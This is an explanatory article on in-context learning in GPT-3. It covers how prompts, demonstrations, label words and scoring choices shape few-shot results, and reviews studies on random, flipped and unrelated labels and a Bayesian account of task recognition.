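# In-context learning in GPT-3: why results depend on the prompt, and how label bias is calibrated

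## How can a language model do a task without being trained on it?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task after reading instructions or a few solved examples in its input, called the prompt, with no change to the model itself. For example, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, a user can write two reviews with their labels, add a third without a label, and take the model's next output as the answer. The name comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 model and tested it this way on more than two dozen datasets.

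The results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same few examples could move a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from near chance to near the best known result. They traced much of this instability to the model's tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the review. Understanding this bias and the corrections for it requires some background on what a language model computes.

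### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" will probably get most of the probability, while after "I went to the", the probability will be spread over hundreds of tokens. Longer text is generated by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the sequence, and running the model again.

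The estimates depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Nobody marked out tasks in that text or labeled it.

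A language model computes an output from an input in one forward pass. Tokens go in, each layer of the network transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below, and the last layer produces probabilities. The forward pass uses the model's weights but doesn't change them. Changing them takes a gradient update, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while people use it, so it only runs forward passes.

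### Fine-tuning and prompting

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the gradient updates on labelled examples of that task. According to Brown and colleagues, this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Fine-tuning gives strong scores on many benchmarks, but every new task needs its own dataset, and a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere.

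Prompting does not change a model's weights. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt, which differ in how many demonstrations (solved examples) they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction in plain language but no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several, usually between 10 and 100 in their tests. Each prompt ends with the query, the unsolved input that the model must answer.

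An instruction alone can leave much of a task unspecified. Brown and colleagues note that even a person asked for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include or how to lay them out. One demonstration makes most of this clear, which is why, they note, people who hire online workers to produce data commonly include one.

The term "few-shot" can be misleading here, because elsewhere in machine learning it usually refers to methods that update a model's weights on a small number of examples. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes in-context learning from those methods on the grounds that it does not update the weights.

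Because the weights do not change, the information about the task is held in the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes the prompt from left to right. Those numbers exist only for that prompt. Changing the prompt immediately produces a different classifier from the same weights, which is why Zhao and colleagues describe prompting as a quick way to build prototypes. It also saves memory, since one copy of the model can serve any number of tasks.

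Brown and colleagues describe learning in a language model as two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which slowly changes the weights and gives the model a broad set of skills and pattern-matching abilities. The inner loop runs within a single sequence of text, during the forward pass, and they use the term in-context learning only for this loop. Pretraining text can give the model practice at the inner loop because tasks sometimes repeat inside one document. For example, if a web page lists English words beside their French equivalents, the later lines are easier to predict for a model that can infer the pattern from the first few.

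Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the inner loop counts as learning. A model that translates after seeing three translated sentences may already have learned to translate in pretraining, using the demonstrations only to identify the task. At the other extreme, it could learn a new skill from the prompt alone. Brown and colleagues expected different tasks to fall at different points along this range. Translation clearly had to be learned in pretraining, while using a made-up word after seeing one definition, or unscrambling the letters of a word, looked more like something learned on the spot. Researchers have since proposed several theories of the inner loop, but Dong and colleagues still called its mechanism unclear.

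### One prompt, from text to answer

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a short prompt. The first line is "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and the second is "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive". The last line, "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:", ends without a label.

The first two lines are demonstrations and "Amazing." is the query. The repeated "Input:" and "Sentiment:" template around the examples is the prompt format. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, one for each class. Any words could serve as labels in principle, but Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful ones, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

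The model runs one forward pass over this text and returns a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens that could follow the final "Sentiment:". To classify the review, the experimenter takes two of these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Next token | Probability from the model | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |
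| Negative | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All other tokens together | 0.20 | left out |

The rescaled probability of Positive is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, and that of Negative is 0.25, so the prediction is Positive. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the classification only compares two probabilities that it computes anyway when predicting text.

Rescaling discards the total probability the model gave to the label words. If the model had given Positive 0.015 and Negative 0.005, with the remaining 98% on other tokens, the result would again be 75% to 25%. A score can therefore look firm even when neither label word was a likely continuation. Demonstrations presumably help, since a prompt that already has a label word after "Sentiment:" twice makes a third one more probable.

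Another way to compare the two labels is by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of Positive's probability divided by Negative's. For the invented figures, that is ln(0.60 / 0.20) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The rescaled figures give the same answer, because rescaling divides both probabilities by the same total. Positive is the more probable label when the log-odds are above zero, Negative is when they are below zero, and the two are tied at zero.

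Log-odds are useful when something pushes every answer in the same direction. Suppose a feature of the prompt, unrelated to the review, triples the ratio in favour of Positive. This always adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A review at 50% moves to 75%, while one at 90% moves only to about 96%.

With more than two classes, we still look up the probability of each label word, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and choose the label with the highest. Dong and colleagues write the general case with a query x, a set of candidate answers Y, and a context C that contains the demonstrations and perhaps an instruction. A scoring function f gives each candidate y a score f(y, C, x), and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score.

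When candidate answers differ in length, comparing their raw probabilities favors shorter ones. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. For example, a four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about 6%, which is lower than that of a one-token answer at 10%. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token, which ranks the four-token answer higher in this example.

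The simplest scoring function reads off the probability of the answer, which must come at the very end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues describe an alternative that inserts each candidate into the text and measures how probable the entire sequence is. This allows the answer to appear anywhere but takes more computation. Another alternative, the channel method, scores how probable the query is given the label.

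Many tasks have no fixed list of answers to compare. Examples include translation and picking the airline out of a request for "a flight on american airlines from toronto to san diego", which Zhao and colleagues included in their tests. For these tasks, the model has to generate its answer token by token. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, which appends the most probable token and runs the model again, and they stopped when the model produced a newline. A newline is a natural stopping point because one follows each demonstration in the prompt.

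Greedy generation can go wrong when a promising first token leads to a poor phrase. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once (four, in their case) and chooses among the finished ones, adjusting for length. They scored the output by exact match with the correct answer or by partial overlap, whichever was standard for each dataset.

### What GPT-3 was, and how later models differ

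GPT-3 is the largest of eight similarly designed models that Brown and colleagues trained, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The name normally refers to the 175-billion version, which was about ten times the size of any earlier language model of its type. Researchers often used the smaller versions too. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and model size matters when interpreting their results.

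All eight GPT-3 models had a context window of 2,048 tokens. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, so the instruction, demonstrations and query all had to fit inside it. This usually limited the maximum number of demonstrations to between 10 and 100. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, accepts 1,050,000 tokens, more than 500 times as many, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

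GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was pretrained and given no further training. It continues text, and it continues an instruction like any other text. Given a bare question, a base model may answer it or may continue with a list of similar questions, since both occur on the web. Solved examples help by making an answer the likely continuation.

OpenAI changed this with InstructGPT, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started from GPT-3, collected people's judgements of which of several outputs they preferred, and used those preferences as a reward signal for further training. The architecture stayed the same, but the resulting models followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. Models with this kind of additional training are called instruction-tuned, and nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today is using one.

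Reasoning models go further and write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how the types of model relate, because it describes several built from one starting point, with every stage published. The larger base model has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3, but it was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly eighteen times as many as GPT-3. From this base model, the team trained an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons at length first. Both were fine-tuned on example responses, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

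Even the Olmo 3 base model differs somewhat from GPT-3, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces late in its base training to prepare it for the training that followed. A "base model" in a paper from 2025 or 2026 may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

The classification procedure above is hard to apply to reasoning models. When a model writes several paragraphs before it answers, the probabilities for the first token after "Sentiment:" do not measure its eventual choice. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide, developers also cannot request token probabilities while reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns it off. Some smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, do have that setting.

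OpenAI has also made fine-tuning harder to get. GPT-6 Astra does not support it, and the company will stop taking new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. That leaves many developers who rely on OpenAI's models with the prompt as the main way to adapt them to a task.

OpenAI also withdrew the original GPT-3 base models in January 2024. It offered two replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which it describes on its *davinci-002* page as "not trained with instruction following." The replacements had a shutdown date of September 28, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Outside researchers who want to repeat the GPT-3 experiments now have to use another model.

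## What did GPT-3's few-shot tests show, and what was chosen by hand?

In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3, with its weights frozen, could match or beat some systems that other researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of examples. On other tests it did no better than guessing. The team designed the prompts used in every test, and for most tasks they published results for only one design.

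GPT-3's few-shot scores are now of historical interest. Lambert's *Lecture 12* (2026), part of a course on training language models, describes a shift from few-shot prompting to "agentic sandboxes", in which a model carries out long tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores were nearly the same, and their differences became clear only in practical use.

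### Scores with zero, one and several demonstrations

TriviaQA contains trivia questions, such as which artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase". GPT-3 had to answer them without looking anything up. It got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. The best fine-tuned model that also worked without documents had reached 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had reached 68.0%.

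Demonstrations helped much more on some tests than on others. The last column below gives the best earlier result that Brown and colleagues listed. Figures are percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU scores, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Test | No demonstrations | One | Several (number) | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64) | 68.0 |
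| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 (64) | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 (64) | 44.5 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 (64) | 39.9 |
| Winograd | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 (7) | 90.1 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 (50) | 78.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 (50) | none given |

WebQuestions and Natural Questions are also sets of factual questions, but GPT-3 scored much lower on them without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues thought that the WebQuestions items, or the style of their answers, might be unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adapt. Demonstrations made almost no difference on Winograd, where the model must identify the noun a pronoun refers to, or on ARC, a set of school science questions.

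The team tested arithmetic with 2,000 random problems of each type, in the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:". With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition but only about 9% of the five-digit ones. To check whether GPT-3 was repeating sums from its training text, they searched that text for the three-digit addition problems and found 17 of the 2,000. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is an error in calculation rather than recall.

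The SuperGLUE benchmark averages scores on eight language tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On the development set, which is labelled data kept separate from the test set for choosing settings, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to outscore BERT-Large.

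Results were very uneven across the eight tasks that make up the average. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of them, in some cases by a wide margin. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0% against BERT-Large's 70.6%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% against 69.6%. WiC has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%.

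With no demonstrations, all eight sizes of GPT-3 scored 0% on the WiC development set. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would get about half right, so the models were probably producing something other than those two words. With one demonstration, every size scored about 50%. The demonstration seems to have helped the models produce answers in the right format without helping them do the task.

On the development set, GPT-3's SuperGLUE average rose from 58.2 with no demonstrations to 68.9 with one, a gain of 10.7 points. WiC is one of eight tasks, so its rise from 0% to 48.6% accounts for about 6 of those points, more than half of the gain, even though GPT-3's score on it was still no better than chance.

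Some test questions might also have been in GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored each benchmark using only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the questions failed this strict check, but most scores barely changed when those questions were left out. Brown and colleagues marked their results on Winograd and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, as possibly inflated.

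### Larger models gained more from demonstrations

Brown and colleagues averaged accuracy across 42 benchmarks and found that, as models got larger, it rose faster with several demonstrations than with none. They cautioned that this average is only a rough guide. The table shows the pattern on three tests, giving the score with no demonstrations first, then the score with several.

| Weights | Winogrande | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition |
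|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 52.0 → 51.3 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.3 → 62.6 | 31.3 → 42.3 | 1.1 → 8.9 |
| 13 billion | 67.9 → 70.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 15.4 → 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 70.2 → 77.7 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 76.9 → 100.0 |

On Winogrande, a harder version of Winograd, demonstrations did not improve the smallest model's score but added 7.5 points to the largest model's. TriviaQA fits the pattern less well, because the gain peaked at about 16 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and fell to 7 in the largest. The largest model could already answer many more questions without demonstrations, which left less room for improvement.

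More demonstrations did not always help. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 73.0% of two-digit additions with one demonstration but only 55.5% with fifty. Brown and colleagues did not explain this drop, though they noted in general that more demonstrations were "usually but not always better".

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" takes the overall trend as a sign that larger models are better at learning from context. Its clearest evidence comes from tests in which GPT-3 had to unscramble words, which it could rarely do without demonstrations.

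### The fill-in-the-blank format for LAMBADA

The LAMBADA test shows most clearly how much the layout of a prompt could matter. Each item is a passage with its last word missing, and the model needs the whole passage to predict it. In one item, two people find a step cut into the rock, and the last sentence breaks off after "there's more than a", where the missing word is "step".

A language model that simply continues the passage has no signal that the next word must be the last. It could reasonably predict "single", as in "more than a single step", but that would count as wrong. Earlier researchers partly solved this by banning words that were likely to lead into more text.

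Brown and colleagues used the prompt instead. They replaced the last word of each passage with a blank, followed by an arrow and the answer. In one of their illustrations, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend, whose name is left blank, and "Bob" appears after the arrow. After several such demonstrations, a model can infer that exactly one word is missing.

GPT-3 scored 86.4% with 15 demonstrations in this fill-in-the-blank format and 76.2% when it continued the plain passage with no demonstrations. The best earlier result was 68.0%. With only one demonstration in the fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, which is lower than its score on the plain passage. The results for all eight model sizes follow.

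| Weights | Plain passage, no demonstrations | Blanks, one demonstration | Blanks, 15 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 350 million | 54.3 | 47.1 | 40.4 |
| 760 million | 60.4 | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 61.1 | 78.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 65.4 | 79.1 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 69.0 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

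With 15 demonstrations, the format lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the score of every model with 2.7 billion or more weights by roughly 9 to 11 points. With one demonstration, it lowered the scores of all eight models, so someone who tested it only that way would have dropped it at any model size. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

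GPT-3's gain on LAMBADA from 76.2% to 86.4% combines the effects of two changes, because the demonstrations and the fill-in-the-blank format were introduced together. The check for memorised test questions includes a score of 77.8% without blanks, which appears to come from a run with demonstrations. If so, demonstrations alone added less than 2 points, and the blanks added almost 9.

### What the team chose by hand

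The team wrote the wording of each prompt. The paper's appendix shows one formatted example for nearly every dataset, and the styles vary a good deal. The prompt for one pronoun test opens with the heading "Final Exam with Answer Key", and the prompt for MultiRC, a reading test, opens with "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY". Both headings were presumably meant to make a correct answer the natural continuation.

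Even closely related tasks got different layouts. ANLI, CB and RTE all ask whether a statement follows from a passage. The ANLI prompt ends with "True, False, or Neither?" The CB prompt puts the same options in lower case, followed by "answer:". The RTE prompt uses "True or False?", also followed by "answer:". Brown and colleagues gave no reason for the differences and no scores for other layouts.

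In some of GPT-3's tests, the prompt's wording changed along with the number of demonstrations. Translation prompts with no demonstrations asked a question, such as what the German translation of a sentence is. Prompts with one or more demonstrations instead put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. GPT-3's score on Romanian-to-English translation nearly doubled with one demonstration, but part of that gain may have come from the new layout, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

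The team also chose the label words, such as "yes" and "no" for WiC, and didn't publish a comparison with other words.

The number of demonstrations varied from 5 for some reading tests to 100 for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. For SuperGLUE the limit was 32, because more would not reliably fit in the context window. Where a dataset had separate development and test sets, the team tried a few numbers on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Other researchers later objected that this inflates few-shot scores, because choosing the number uses labelled examples that never appear in the prompt.

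The team drew the demonstrations at random, usually from the dataset's training examples. LAMBADA had no suitable training set, so they drew from its development set. Winograd is a single set of 273 questions, so its demonstrations came from the same set as the test questions.

The team also chose how to score answers. For most multiple-choice tasks they compared likelihood per token, but on three datasets they divided each answer's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a generic cue such as "Answer:", because this raised their development scores. For Winograd they compared the probability of the rest of the sentence after each candidate noun. In one item, Grace trades her sweater for a jacket, and the model's choice depended on whether "looks dowdy on her" was more probable after "the sweater" or after "the jacket".

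WiC is the one task for which Brown and colleagues described trying to improve a poor score with different prompts. The published prompt gives two sentences, asks whether a word "is used in the same way in the two sentences above", and ends with "answer:". They tried a number of other phrasings and formulations, none of which did well, but did not publish those prompts, their scores or how many there were.

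Their explanation was that GPT-3 is weak at comparing two pieces of text. It also did poorly on ANLI and relatively poorly on RTE and CB, which require comparisons too. They suggested that this weakness might come from the model's design, since it reads only from left to right and cannot reread the first sentence after seeing the second. This is plausible, and the failures on related tasks support it. But a handful of unpublished prompts is weak evidence that no prompt would have worked, especially since the right layout raised the LAMBADA score by nearly 9 points.

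For the other tasks, readers do not know whether the published prompt was the first one tried or the best of several. If it was the best, the scores show what GPT-3 could do with a well-chosen prompt, and a typical user's first attempt would probably do worse.

### What the tests left unmeasured

Brown and colleagues did measure some effects of the prompt. They compared zero, one and several demonstrations on nearly every task, and they tracked the average SuperGLUE score as they increased the number of demonstrations to 32. On one task, which asked the model to remove stray symbols from a word, it did better when the prompt included an instruction. They also compared the two LAMBADA layouts.

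The GPT-3 tests did not measure how much accuracy changes when the same demonstrations are reordered or replaced with others. For six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, every test question came with a new random set of 32 demonstrations. Each of those scores is therefore an average over many prompts, which would have hidden much of this variation.

If half of all possible prompts gave 90% accuracy and the other half gave 60%, the averaged score would be about 75%. Someone who wrote one prompt and used it for every question would get either 90% or 60%, and couldn't tell which from the published figure.

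The team reran the tests with newly drawn demonstrations as part of its check for memorised questions. On the SuperGLUE development sets, GPT-3's score moved from 77.5% to 76.0% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), from 72.9% to 71.5% on RTE and from 55.3% to 51.4% on WiC. These changes are small, but averaging over hundreds of prompts would make them small even if results differed a lot from one prompt to another.

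The two remaining SuperGLUE tasks, WSC and MultiRC, used the same demonstrations for every question. On WSC, the pronoun test with the exam heading, the score went from 75.0% to 76.9% between runs, a difference of two questions out of 104. This compares fixed prompts, but two prompts are too few to estimate how much scores vary from one prompt to another.

For ANLI, Brown and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 1.2 points. This reflects the limited size of the 1,500-question development set, not the choice of prompt.

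"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also does not report how often GPT-3 gave each answer. On WiC, a model that always answered "yes" would score about 50%, and so would a model that read both sentences and guessed. These problems would need different fixes, but accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

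## What does the model take from the examples?

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new rule from the demonstrations or only uses them to identify a task it already knows, the label words and the layout of the answer. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition.

A model pretrained on a large part of the web needs no example to connect praise with the word "Positive". In the film-review prompt, the line "Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive" may therefore help only by making clear that the task is to judge sentiment and answer with one of two words. When the labels are correct, task learning and task recognition lead to the same answer, so an ordinary accuracy score can't separate them.

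Researchers therefore changed the labels in the demonstrations. The table gives the expected accuracy of each process on its own, for a two-class task that the model can already do well, with equally common classes.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Task recognition only | Task learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| All flipped, so that good reviews are "Negative" | High | Far below 50% |
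| Unrelated words, such as "foo" and "bar" | About 50% | High |

### Unscrambling words

The unscrambling tests were five types of word puzzle that Brown and colleagues devised. They thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the pretraining text, but they couldn't confirm it. The figures are the percentage of puzzles that the largest model solved.

| Puzzle | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
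|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stray symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 9 | 26 | 40 |
| Rotate the letters back into place | lyinevitab → inevitably | 4 | 22 | 38 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

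Some of the improvement from zero to one demonstration may come from seeing the answer format, as it did on WiC. Format can't easily explain the gains between one demonstration and 100, because a single example already shows what an answer looks like, so those gains are evidence for task learning.

However, GPT-3 did not learn the whole skill from the prompt. It could already spell "succession", and the demonstrations may have helped it combine abilities it had. It solved almost no reversed-word problems to begin with, and a hundred demonstrations made no difference.

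### Random labels barely lowered the average

The strongest early evidence for task recognition came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 demonstrations, then replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's label words, so a terrible review might be labeled "Positive". They tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, although GPT-3 and one other large model ran on only six of them. They tested each model with two ways of scoring answers, the probability of the label given the query (the direct method) and the probability of the query given the label (the channel method).

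Random labels in the demonstrations lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Nearly every model lost between 0 and 5 points, and demonstrations with random labels still generally beat no demonstrations. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. With these, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

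If the pairing of inputs with labels matters so little, something else in the demonstrations must be helping. Min and colleagues changed the other features one at a time:

- **The inputs.** They replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups.
- **The label words.** They replaced the labels with random English words. With the direct method, scores fell by 5 to 16 points. With the channel method they fell by 2 points at most.
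- **The pairing format.** They listed only the inputs, or only the labels. This was about as bad as having no demonstrations, or worse.

A prompt therefore needed text of the right kind, followed by the right label words, in a repeating pattern. Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means capturing the rule that links inputs to labels. The models do learn in the looser sense of adapting to the inputs, labels and format and becoming more accurate. Min and colleagues therefore warned that prompting may fail on any task whose rule the model did not pick up in pretraining.

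This conclusion is slightly stronger than the random-label test supports. In a two-class task, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the demonstrations contain no consistent rule. High accuracy with these labels shows that the model can do the task without a rule in the prompt, but not that a consistent rule would have no effect.

### Correct labels matter more on some datasets

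A few months later, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reported cases that the averages had hidden. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. A gap that large means the model was following the labels in the prompt.

To measure the effect more generally, Yoo and colleagues varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. Across 17 classification datasets, GPT-J's line had a slope of 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. On that line, making half of the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

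Much of the disagreement comes from the set-up. Yoo and colleagues' main comparison was between their own result, which used the direct method on all 17 datasets, and a result from Min and colleagues that used the channel method on five. The channel method was much less sensitive to wrong labels. Yoo and colleagues also measured plain accuracy, while Min and colleagues used a score that gives each class equal weight.

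Yoo and colleagues also found that the datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones on which the model hardly beat guessing. If a model can't do a task with correct labels, wrong labels can't lower its accuracy much. Min and colleagues had noted that, with the direct method, three of their models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Including such datasets in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

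Pan and colleagues then tested the two processes separately on 16 classification datasets, using several sizes of GPT-3 and two other model families. They isolated task recognition by giving the examples random labels. To isolate task learning, they removed every hint about the task from the prompt and used numbers as labels. Because a number can itself suggest a class, as "0" can suggest the negative class, they drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt.

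Task recognition hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. A GPT-3 model with about 350 million weights already scored around 10 points above guessing when given eight demonstrations with random labels. Task learning improved with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models mostly did worse with number labels than with random ones, but the largest GPT-3, given 16 demonstrations, did as well with number labels as with ordinary correct labels. The gain was larger for sentiment than for harder tasks that ask whether one statement follows from another.

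These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. Min and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size rely mainly on task recognition.

### Larger models follow flipped labels

Flipping every label puts the two processes in conflict, because the demonstrations then follow a consistent rule that is the opposite of what the model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, with 16 demonstrations per class, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that follows the prompt should therefore do worse than random guessing.

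Small models mostly gave the same answers when the labels in the examples were flipped. The clearest reversal came from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, whose accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Had it reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time.

The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about chance. The rule in the prompt offset what they had learned in pretraining but did not replace it, so for GPT-3 this experiment supports a mixture of the two processes.

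The same team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which forces a model to use the rule in the demonstrations. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM model with 8 billion and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, but the version with 540 billion did much better.

Instruction tuning affected both processes. Google's Flan-PaLM models are PaLM models with additional training on tasks phrased as instructions. The smallest one beat its PaLM counterpart by 9.6 points on unrelated labels, so the extra training improved task learning. But when the labels were flipped, Flan-PaLM never did worse than random guessing, while an ordinary PaLM model's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The extra training strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of the label words even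 more, making those meanings harder to override.

### Identifying the task by Bayesian inference

These experiments show what models do with demonstrations. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that they do it essentially by recognizing the task.

Xie and colleagues start from the idea that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden kind the document's concept. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

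Now take the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". The model has never seen this exact list, but it can ask which concept would make such lines likely. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two concepts, and the next word gives a nationality under one and an occupation under the other. Before any demonstrations, nationality has a weight of 20% and occupation 80%. Each demonstration has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the occupation concept. After one demonstration, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so nationality now has a weight of 60%. Suppose also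 that "Polish" has a probability of 0.5 after "Marie Curie was" under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the occupation concept.

| Demonstrations | Weight on nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.49 |

Each demonstration adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the log-odds in favour of nationality. The model had already learned Marie Curie's nationality, and the demonstrations only make that information relevant, without changing it.

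Real prompts complicate this calculation because they join unrelated examples. Biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between demonstrations adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the prediction still approaches the best possible accuracy as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each one adds more evidence about the right concept than its join takes away. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs are evidence too. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that realistic inputs help even when the labels are random.

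To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five known concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, and also when the prompts came from concepts that were missing from the training text.

Their models also reproduced GPT-3's sensitivity to order. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. The arithmetic above would not predict this, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. Xie and colleagues did not derive the effect from their theory.

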